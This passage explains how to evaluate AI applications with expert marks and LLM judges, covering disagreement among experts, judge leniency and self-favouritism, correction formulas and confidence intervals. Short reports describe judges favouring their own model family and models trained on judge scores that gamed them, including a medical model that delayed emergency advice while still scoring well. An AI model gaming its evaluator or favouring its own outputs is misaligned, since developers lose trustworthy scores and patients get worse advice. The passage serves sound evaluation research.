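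Averaging the marks doesn't solve this. The examiners gave that essay 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, a middling mark that none of them thought it deserved.

Another method scores each answer by the share of experts who accept it, so an answer accepted by seven of ten gets 0.7 instead of a pass. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose six of ten experts accept every answer from system A. All ten accept half of system B's answers, and four of ten accept the other half. By majority vote, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. By average acceptance, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. The average reflects the experts' disagreement over A's answers, which the majority vote discards.

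Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping this information so that readers can tell a wrong answer from one that sided with a minority of physicians. But making that distinction takes more markers than most teams can afford. With two markers per answer, as in nearly all of HealthBench's cases, a score of 0.5 could mean that half the profession would object or that one physician was tired and made a mistake. A small team could have two experts mark every answer, then ask five or six more about the answers on which those two disagree.

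### One standard or several?

A single standard makes it clear who is responsible. If a trainee loses a finger after following the assistant's advice, the plant will have to say what the advice should have been and who approved it. Saying that some operators would have passed the answer is a poor defence. A single standard also keeps scores comparable between versions. Without one, a team could excuse almost any failure as a difference of opinion, because someone can usually be found to defend a bad answer.

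An answer that breaks a safety rule or law should fail even when an expert disagrees with that rule or law. For example, the general criteria behind *ClinConsensus* prohibit models from recommending drugs that China's medicines regulator hasn't approved. A physician may sincerely believe that such a drug is better, but an answer recommending it should still fail.

The same example supports using different standards in different places. *ClinConsensus* gives priority to Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, then those from farther away. A hospital in Nairobi that adopted the benchmark's answer key unchanged would penalise answers for following Kenyan rules. A Chinese hospital and a Kenyan one could each apply a single strict standard, but there is no reason for the two standards to be the same.

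Even within one place, a single standard can be too narrow. If the answer key for Anna's question accepts only October, developers who adjust the application to raise its score will teach it to prefer October, and clients for whom January is better will get worse advice. Anna would also never learn that there was a choice. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly argues that in subjective evaluations, researchers should study the differences between experts and not just treat them as errors.

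Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle disagreement for each criterion, rather than choosing one policy for the whole benchmark. Whether a note preserved the instruction to seek emergency care is a factual question, so experts should settle any disagreement and use one verdict. Whether the note was complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so they would keep the clinicians' individual ratings and check whether a judge's mark falls within their range. They also recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they split, and checking whether another defensible answer key would change the conclusion. If version 7 beats version 6 under the strict operator's marks but loses under the other operator's, the team knows which kind of operator will prefer the new version, but shouldn't call it an improvement yet.

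### A good answer that isn't in the key

Even a key with several accepted answers will miss some valid ones. When a reply matches nothing in the key but looks sound, failing it automatically would penalise the application for the key's gaps, while passing it on appearance alone would let through well-written wrong answers.

A better procedure is to set the reply aside for a second expert who hasn't seen the key. That expert should say whether a competent professional could give this advice to this person, and name a rule, guideline or established practice that supports it. If the advice breaks a binding rule, it fails. If the support is sound, the team adds the answer to the key and re-marks the other replies to that question. If the expert can't decide because a fact is missing, the question needs to be revised.

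The team should review failed replies from every system it compares. If it reviews only its own application's failures, it will add that application's alternative answers to the key and leave out equally good ones from competitors. The application's score will then rise relative to theirs even if its advice is no better.

The grader also has to compare a reply with each accepted answer separately. Suppose one agronomist recommends planting a slow-maturing bean at the first rains, and another recommends planting a fast-maturing bean two weeks later. Software that pools the facts from both answers would give full marks to a reply that recommends planting the slow-maturing bean two weeks after the first rains. Neither agronomist would defend that advice, and the crop might run out of rain before it ripens.

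## Can a language model do the marking?

A marker has to understand the advice to tell the two planting plans apart. An LLM judge may be able to do that, and much faster than an agronomist. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge that Croxford and colleagues built to score summaries of patient records. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about 10 minutes. Its scores were close to the physicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

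Other judges have passed nearly every dangerous answer in a test. How well a judge performs depends on the field, the kind of answer and the judge's instructions, so a team can't assume that a judge that worked elsewhere will work for its own application.

### What the judge sees and returns

The judge's prompt usually contains the question, the answer to be marked, a reference answer or rubric, and instructions for using them. The judge may return a pass or fail, a score for each criterion, or a choice between two answers.

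*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, gave five language model judges the full rubric, four example answers with human scores, and an instruction to ignore length and phrasing. Each judge returned 11 scores and a short justification. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) also required quotations to support the verdict, so that a person can check it more quickly.

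Small choices in the prompt can greatly affect how a model marks. The global health researchers included scored examples because earlier work had found them helpful, but in Croxford and colleagues' tests examples made GPT-4o and some other judges worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes doctors' notes, in which the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another. A team that edits the prompt, or whose supplier updates the model, is therefore using a different judge.

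Several judges can also form a panel and vote, or average their scores, though this multiplies the cost.

### How close do judges come to experts?

LLM judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models agreed with people's preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time (cited in DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*). Szymanski and colleagues found lower agreement in two specialist fields, dietetics and mental health, where models' agreement with experts was often only in the mid-60% range (cited in Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*).

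Newer judges can do much better, at least on short answers. In July 2026, Philipp and colleagues published a German clinical study based on flashcards that medical students use to revise for their state exam. Each card is a sentence with one gap. Five language models filled the gaps on 3,800 cards, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or declined to mark them. All ten physicians marked the same 200 cards, and at least two were assigned to each of the rest.

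Markers had to do more than match words. On four-fifths of the cards, none of the five models reproduced the reference answer word for word. For a question about which vitamin is important for blood clotting, where the reference answer is "vitamin K", "phylloquinone" is correct because it is a chemical name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague to be correct.

On the 200 shared cards, pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on which model had written them, and their average kappa was 0.61. The judges' verdicts, however, were compared with the majority of all ten physicians. A majority is steadier than any one colleague, so it is easier to agree with. For a fair comparison, Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which raised the physicians' average kappa to 0.71:

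| Marker | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Declined to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 88.3% | 0.71 | 2.7% to 13.7%, rising with difficulty |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 | never |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.0% | 0.60 | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 0.60 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 0.56 | 0.1% |
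| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 0.44 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.33 | 6.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash came so close to the physicians that 200 cards are too few to tell whether it was really behind. The judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have come out since, so current judges can probably do at least as well on questions like these. But an answer that fills a single gap can't leave much out, and the study doesn't show how well the same judges would mark several paragraphs of advice.

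Using a panel of judges brought almost no improvement. The researchers tried every combination of three, five or seven of the better judges, and the best panel's kappa was only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, even though choosing the panel on the same 200 cards should have inflated its kappa. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when they used judges' scores to train a model, averaging two judges gave a result between those of the two judges alone.

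### When should a judge decline?

Physicians more often declined to mark an answer as the cards got harder, but most of the model judges almost never declined. The prompt may partly explain this, because it described each model as a medical expert and allowed it to decline only if it lacked the expertise to mark the answer.

Declining is useful if the judge declines answers it would have marked wrongly. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and gets 120 wrong. If it passes 100 to an expert, including 60 that it would have got wrong, its error rate on the remaining 900 falls to 6.7%. If it picks the 100 at random, they will include about 12 of its errors, and its error rate will stay at about 12%. Philipp and colleagues didn't test whether the judges tended to decline the answers they would have got wrong. The two judges that declined most were also the least accurate on the rest, so declining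 often doesn't indicate that a judge is good.

A team can instead use disagreement between judges to find doubtful answers. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, a study in Turkish and English, used another model for the 331 responses, about 24% of the total, where its panel had no majority on a critical item. A team could send only such answers to an expert, which would cut the expert's workload by about three-quarters. The team would still miss errors that the judges share, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that people also review a random sample of the answers on which all the judges agreed.

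### Favouritism or leniency?

Five of the nine judges in the German study had also written answers. Four of them rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points less favourably. In five of six comparisons, judges also rated another model from their own family more favourably, by 4 to 12 points.

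These differences may partly reflect general leniency. Suppose a judge passes 80% of its own answers, while other judges pass 70% of them. If it also passes 75% of everyone else's answers, while the other judges pass 65%, it is 10 points more lenient in both cases and doesn't favour its own answers. Philipp and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate general leniency from a judge's bias towards its own answers.

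Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, separated the effects of which model wrote the reply, which judge marked it, and whether both came from the same company. He took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models reply. A safe reply would ask about the missing information or qualify its advice. Four judges, one from each model's developer, marked all 200 replies. Afrasyab then analysed the 800 verdicts with a separate term for each effect.

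Some favouritism remained after this adjustment, about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Removing a model's own company from the panel changed which model appeared safest. The p-value was 0.04, about the lowest this test can produce, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models. Including more companies would give stronger evidence.

All four judges were also more lenient than one of the two independent clinicians, but not all were more lenient than the other. Both clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, marked 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The judges passed 66% to 84%, while the independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%.

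The deletions were crude, and 14 of the 33 shortened messages in this sample could still be answered. But that doesn't explain the judges' leniency. When Afrasyab looked only at clinical questions with important information missing, the gap between the judges and the majority of the three physicians grew from 21 points to 29.

A much smaller study, *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, found a similar result. The language model judge's average ratings on ten cases were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a three-point scale.

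If a judge is equally lenient with every version of an application, the leniency matters less for ranking the versions than for checking them against a pass mark. The best version can still rank first, but a score of 80% no longer shows that 80% of the answers are good enough. If the judge favours some versions over others, the ranking can change too.

The simplest protection is to use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. The dietary study used one for every response, and added judges from three other companies, none of which marked answers from its own company's model. Afrasyab points out that these exclusions give each model a different panel. If the strictest judge comes from a model's own company, that model gets a more lenient panel than its rivals.

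### Choosing a judge for legal work

A judge that marks one task well can mark another poorly, even within the same profession. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this when they built *PLAWBENCH*, a test of Chinese legal practice with 850 questions and about 12,500 criteria. Some questions call for an analysis of a dispute and others for a legal document. In the consultation questions, a client tells a confused story and the model has to ask for the facts that would decide the case.

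Before choosing a judge, they sampled at least 10% of the questions in each legal field and had three legal experts grade every response. They then calculated how closely the scores of three candidate judges followed the experts':

| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

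These are correlations, so 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini, which was best or nearly best on every task. A team that checked only case analysis could easily have chosen GPT-5.1 and got unreliable marks for consultations. The figures for consultations and drafting may be imprecise, because the benchmark has only 60 consultation and 40 drafting questions, and a tenth of those would be six and four.

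Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. A judge whose scores were all 15 points higher than the experts' would still correlate perfectly with them. The check supports using Gemini to rank models, but it doesn't show that a lawyer would give 66% to a model that Gemini scores at 66%.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview marked 24 models, including itself. It finished fourth, so any bias towards its own answers didn't put it first. But it was only 0.12 points behind third place, and a tiny bias in either direction could have decided the order of those two models.

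### Agreement between judges is not enough

Some teams check judges only against each other. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on three sets of 100 questions about mobile networks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash marked every answer as correct or incorrect. The judges were given the reference answer but instructed to rely mainly on their own knowledge of telecommunications. Average agreement between pairs of judges was at least 90% for every model and question set.

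The team interprets this as evidence that the scores are sound, and that low marks on one set reflect real weaknesses in the models. It does show that replacing one judge with another wouldn't change the scores much. But no engineer marked the answers, so the judges could all be making the same mistakes. Afrasyab's judges agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.65) than with the physicians' majority (0.20 to 0.43).

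A high agreement rate can also hide a real disagreement between judges. On fault diagnosis, both Gemini judges passed about 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, while GPT-5.5 passed 82%. GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them on 86% of the answers, but judges with those pass rates would agree on about 78% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36. GPT-5.5 may have been too strict, or it may have caught mistakes that both Gemini judges missed. An engineer could have settled this by reading the disputed answers, probably fewer than 20.

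The panel's make-up also affects the result. Two of the three judges were Gemini models, so their verdict would have decided any majority vote in which they gave the same answer. Sengupta and colleagues averaged the three scores instead, but this still gave the Gemini models two-thirds of the weight.

### Unsafe and incomplete answers that pass

Overall agreement matters less if the judge's mistakes could hurt someone. Abou Mrad and colleagues report two such failures in their November 2026 review of clinical evaluation.

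*Large language models as judges for clinical generative AI evaluation* (Gershon and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on a decision-support system for children's medicine. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when prompted for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They could apparently tell better answers from worse ones but set the threshold for passing far too low. A team could therefore keep the graded scale and choose its own cut-off using expert-marked answers.

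DeLucia and colleagues' *Same verdict, different reasons* (2026) examines language models as judges of chatbot answers for patients. The judges were near chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that something was missing, they rarely identified the same omission. A developer who fixed the omission the judge identified would often have left the clinicians' concern unaddressed.

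Language model judges are generally weak at spotting omissions. In *LLM judges verify presence, not absence* (2026), also cited in the review, Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each of a set of clinical notes. Eight judge designs were little better than chance at telling the note with the missing fact from the original, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't help. Detection partly recovered when the judge had to take the facts from the conversation one at a time and look for each in the note.

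This is a strong reason to give a judge a list of required facts, such as the waiting period before harvest, instead of only asking whether an answer is complete.

Judges did far better than in Gershon and colleagues' test when they rated how mental health chatbots handled signs of suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of a safety test for these chatbots, compared the judges' ratings with clinicians' ratings. By consensus, the clinicians identified a high potential for harm 106 times. The judges caught 77% to 85% of these, so even the best one missed 16. GPT-4o, one of the judges, was about as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it.

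### Checking a judge and correcting its score

To find out how often its judge makes mistakes, a team needs experts to mark some of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the experts check only answers that the judge failed, they will miss the bad ones it passed. In the study of evidence-sufficiency prompting, also by Afrasyab, the researchers picked cases likely to produce unsafe answers, based on what information was missing and which prompt the model had received. They didn't use the judges' verdicts to choose, so the selection didn't favour errors that the judges had already caught.

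Suppose operators mark 220 of the pump assistant's answers. They pass 160, and the judge passes 152 of those. Its sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, is 152/160 = 0.95. The operators fail the other 60, and the judge fails 36 of those. Its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is 36/60 = 0.60. (Abou Mrad and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of failures that the judge detects, which swaps the two terms.)

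The judge's observed pass rate combines good answers that it rightly passes with bad answers that it wrongly passes. If *t* is the true pass rate:

$$\text{observed rate} = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - t) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for *t* gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

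If the judge passes 80% of a new batch of answers, the true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. The 80% is too high because the judge wrongly passed many more answers than it wrongly failed.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how precisely the team knows the error rates. With only 60 bad answers to estimate it from, specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.71, and that uncertainty alone puts the pass rate between about 65% and 77%. Bad answers are usually scarcer than good ones, so the team may have to look for more of them.

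No correction can make up for a judge that hardly distinguishes good answers from bad. Suppose a judge passes 98% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. The correction then divides by 0.98 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.03, so a change of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 33 points.

The correction also fixes only the total. It doesn't identify which of the passed answers are bad, so a developer still can't find them, and a user could still receive one.

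The result also depends on how reliable the experts' marks are. Afrasyab's two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70% of the same replies, so calibrating the judge against one instead of the other would give a very different corrected score.

### When the judge errs more on one system

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. They may differ if one system makes mistakes that are easier to overlook or belongs to the same model family as the judge.

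Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 70%, and the judge passes 95% of good answers from either. A's mistakes are mostly omissions in fluent text, and the judge catches 60% of them. B's are mostly wrong numbers, and the judge catches 80%. The judge therefore passes 78.5% of A's answers and 72.5% of B's, so A appears to lead by six points although their true pass rates are equal.

Correcting both scores with the average specificity of 0.70 gives A 74.6% and B 65.4%, which widens the false lead to nine points. The team needs expert marks for each system to estimate separate error rates.

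Even a judge with constant error rates understates the difference between two versions. It multiplies the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.55 in the pump example, so an improvement of 10 points would be measured as 5.5. Two judges can therefore give different estimates of the same improvement even if neither is biased towards one version.

Afrasyab's prompting study shows how large such disagreements can be. It tested instructions meant to stop models from giving definite medical advice on too little evidence. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, unsafe, overconfident responses fell by 24.7 points when scored by the main judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The instructions also led to fewer correct diagnoses, so a team deciding whether the safety improvement justified that loss would need to know which judge was more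 accurate.

The judge's error rates can also change when a team uses its scores to improve the application. By repeatedly keeping the higher-scoring version, the team fixes mistakes that the judge catches but may keep those it misses. The remaining mistakes are harder for the judge to detect, so the earlier estimate of its specificity is now too high.

This effect is clearest when developers train a model directly on a judge's scores. Liu and colleagues found that training with one judge increased the share of the model's responses that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model that learned to delay decisive advice, such as calling the emergency services, and make up the lost points with additional advice. They recommend that assessors who don't know the judge's scores test the changed system on held-back cases.

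### Combining a few expert marks with many machine marks

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids carrying error rates over from one system to another. The judge marks a large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample from the same system. The team measures how far the judge's average was from the experts' on that sample and adjusts the large-scale score by the difference:

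$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on the large set} + \text{average of (expert mark} - \text{judge's mark) on the sample}$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 220 answers from the same version, the judge passes 176 and the operators pass 160. The average difference is (160 − 176)/220, or −7.3 percentage points, so the estimate is again about 73%.

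The operators' sample gives the 73% estimate by itself, and the judge's marks only make it more precise. How much they help depends on how often the judge is right about individual answers. In this example, the judge disagrees with the operators on 32 of the 220 answers. Adding its 2,000 marks makes the estimate about as precise as 277 expert marks would, which saves the operators from marking 57 more answers. If the judge disagreed on only 5% of answers, and wrongly passed as many as it wrongly failed, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 650 expert marks.

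A judge can match the experts' average marks and still save very little work. The farm-advice judge in the AIEP test came close to the agronomists' average, but its marks correlated only weakly with theirs, so adding them to a small sample of the agronomists' marks would have helped little.

To compare two versions, the operators should mark both versions' answers to the same random questions. Each version then gets its own adjustment, so the result isn't biased even if the judge is much more lenient towards one of them.

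### What can a team do without any expert marks?

Many teams have no expert marks. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, 13 of which had no expert validation. The October 2026 dental hygiene study by DeShong and colleagues shows how much a team can do without expert marks.

DeShong and colleagues trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training material, and no dental expert had checked it. Five judges then scored 1,200 replies on seven qualities, including correctness, completeness and safety. The researchers screened the judges in stages and have proposed an expert review, but they have not yet carried it out.

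Some faults were visible in the raw scores. In four of the six sets of replies, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply full marks for following instructions, so that score couldn't separate good replies from bad ones. Qwen3.8-27B gave scores that weren't on the marking scale 8% of the time.

The marking models also failed to penalise obviously broken replies. Qwen3-8B sometimes did not stop generating text, and nearly all of the 35 replies that reached the length limit ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Granite-4.2-30B scored these 35 almost as high for relevance as other replies (0.98 against 0.99), and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete.

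The team also compared three judges that can run on local computers with two larger commercial ones, and kept those that matched the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges matched each other. This test is weak for some qualities. The two commercial judges' safety scores had a correlation of only 0.34, so a local judge could pass while often disagreeing with both. The test would also penalize a local judge that was right when both commercial judges were wrong.

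DeShong and colleagues found no judge that clearly favoured its own model family, but they could have missed a modest bias because they had 200 replies from each fully trained model.

The judges differed far more in strictness than the two coaches differed in quality. For correctness, the same Granite replies averaged 0.73 from one judge and 0.95 from another, while no judge put the two coaches more than 0.04 apart. The team counted a coach as better on a quality only if several judges found a clear difference in the same direction, and neither coach met that standard on any quality. The team leaned towards Granite, partly because it had produced no runaway replies. Individual judges found clear differences on some qualities, so a team using only one judge could have reported a winner.

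Teams can also test a judge without marking anything themselves, by deliberately damaging the material it judges. Hossain and colleagues tested a judge that checks how well software has traced power lines in drone photographs. They ran it repeatedly on the same images to see whether its scores were stable, then added fog, rain, snow, shadow and glare to see whether its scores and confidence fell. For farm advice, a team could take a trusted answer, multiply the insecticide dose by ten in one copy and delete the waiting period from another. A judge that gives all three versions the same mark isn't fit for the job. A judge that catches both changes could still miss the application's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot.

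None of these checks can show which judge is right when judges disagree. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented content in 39 dental replies that the other four judges had accepted. It may have detected real errors that the others missed, or it may have raised 39 false alarms. A dental hygienist could find out by checking the replies, which would take just over three hours at five minutes each.

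## How much can a score from a small test set show?

Even if an expert grades every answer accurately, the score depends on which questions are in the test. The agronomists in the AIEP initiative used 114 of the many thousands of questions that farmers might ask, and a different 114 would have produced a somewhat different score.

### How far off could the score be?

Suppose an application answers 97 of 114 questions correctly, or about 85%, and the questions are a random sample of what farmers ask. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the true rate, depends on the share of correct answers *p* and the number of questions *n*:

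$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{114}} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, in each direction, from roughly 78% to 92%. If the team repeated the test with many fresh sets of 114 questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of different sizes and found that with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the score is 0% or 100%. An application that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true rate is certain to be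 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. For a score of 20 out of 20, either gives a range from about 84% to 100%. For 97 out of 114, the Wilson interval runs from 77% to 90%. But no interval corrects for a skewed choice of questions.

### Comparing two versions

Telling two versions apart takes far more questions than most teams expect. Suppose the versions have true rates of 83.5% and 86.5%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each version answers its own set of questions, each set needs about:

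$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

If both versions answer the same questions, neither can benefit from an easier set. Only the questions that exactly one version gets right then affect the comparison. Suppose these make up 8% of the total, with the better version alone right on 5.5% and the other alone right on 2.5%. The number needed falls to:

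$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 700$$

At the rates in Mercor's advertisement, writing and checking 700 questions would cost $105,000 to $126,000. With 114 questions, the two versions would differ on about nine. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The difference would be significant only if one version did better on at least eight of the nine.

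A team can still use a small test set to choose between two versions. If they cost the same and seem equally safe, it makes sense to install the one with the higher score, even if its lead could be luck. But the team shouldn't report that lead as an improvement.

### Similar questions add less information

These formulas assume that each question is independent of the others. Ten questions about the same bean disease aren't independent, because an application that misunderstands the disease will probably get most of them wrong.

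Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with variants of school maths problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was just as narrow in the second case, but it contained the true score only about half the time.

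A standard correction estimates how many independent questions the set is worth. If the questions come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For the maths variants, ρ was about 0.74, so 100 questions in groups of ten were worth about 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the coding tasks are grouped by software project, ρ was typically only 0.04. Farm questions probably fall between the two. If the 114 questions covered 19 crops with six questions each, and ρ were 0.1, they would be worth 76 independent questions, and the margin would grow from 6.6 points to about 8.

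Analysts can also correct the standard error after the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) did this for two popular benchmarks and found that the corrected error could be more than three times the ordinary one. The correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups, so Qiu suggests estimating ρ in advance from a pilot or from other systems' results. Spreading the questions over as many topics as possible is better still. A team that has already sorted its users' queries into groups, as Digital Green did, could take one question from each.

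### Error bars that leave out the questions

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question, and an LLM judge can mark the same answer differently each time. Both add to the uncertainty that comes from testing on a small sample of questions, and a published margin of error may cover only one or two of these three sources.

Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of answers from each system for the professional questions in their Office benchmark and had the judges mark each set three times. The answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the marking. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 59.3% ± 1.1 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.8% ± 0.6 points. The intervals don't overlap, which the researchers see as support for the ranking.

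That is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Thinking does better on these 120 questions. But the margins of error come only from repeated runs on the same questions, so they don't show whether it would also lead on another 120. Suppose the gap between the two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. A different set of 120 questions could then move the average gap by 2.7 points, which is more than the lead.

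Other published margins of error need the same scrutiny. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page of leaderboards, reports a margin of error for the top model of 4.8 points on 100 accounting tasks and 1.4 points on 85 engineering tasks. A smaller set is unlikely to give a much more precise score, so the engineering margin probably leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

Repeated runs are still useful, because they cost far less than new questions. If each question gets *k* answers, the standard error becomes:

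$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance from differences between questions, and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between answers to the same question. If a third of the variance in the farm example comes from repeated runs, collecting five answers per question cuts the margin from 6.6 points to 5.6, and unlimited runs would cut it only to 5.4.

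Repeated runs help much more when two systems answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a gap must be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. For two models that each score around 50%, the gap must be 11 points if the analyst ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

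Repeating the marking also reduces random variation, though it doesn't correct consistent leniency. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge that compares two answers once on each of 100 questions will differ from its own usual verdict on about 14 of them. Taking the majority of 11 attempts reduces this to about five. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the variation from rerunning the judge was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so the paper advises treating its ranking as broad tiers.

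### Right once or right every time?

An average score also doesn't show whether an application answers a question equally well each time a user asks it. Suppose two applications each answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it answers any question. If each question comes up four times, the first application answers 90% of them correctly all four times, and the second only $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The team could warn users about the first application's weak topics, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

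*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

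The drop would probably be smaller for most text applications, because 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the test contains more questions that models get wrong than a random set of easy questions would.

Professional tasks can produce much larger drops. In Mercor (2026), a report on a revised test of AI agents in professional work, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model but solved only 56.3% of the tasks in every one of its four runs. Some rivals solved more tasks at least once, so a customer who can check each result and try again might reasonably prefer one of them. A firm that sends the first result straight to clients should prefer GPT-6 Astra.

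### When every system scores near the top

A test can't separate good systems if they all answer nearly everything correctly, as happened with the farm-advice models. On Mercor's leaderboard for AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the top five models all score 100%. A perfect score on so few problems is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 89%, so these models could still differ considerably.

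*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the gaps between the five best models were small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. But the count of 29 depends heavily on how the method calculates uncertainty. It uses the square root of the number of questions, and so treats a set of 10,000 as if it had 100. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The formula also gives small benchmarks more uncertainty, which accounts for part of their higher saturation.

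Saturation isn't always bad. If the test is a fair sample of the work, near-perfect scores may mean that the systems can do it.

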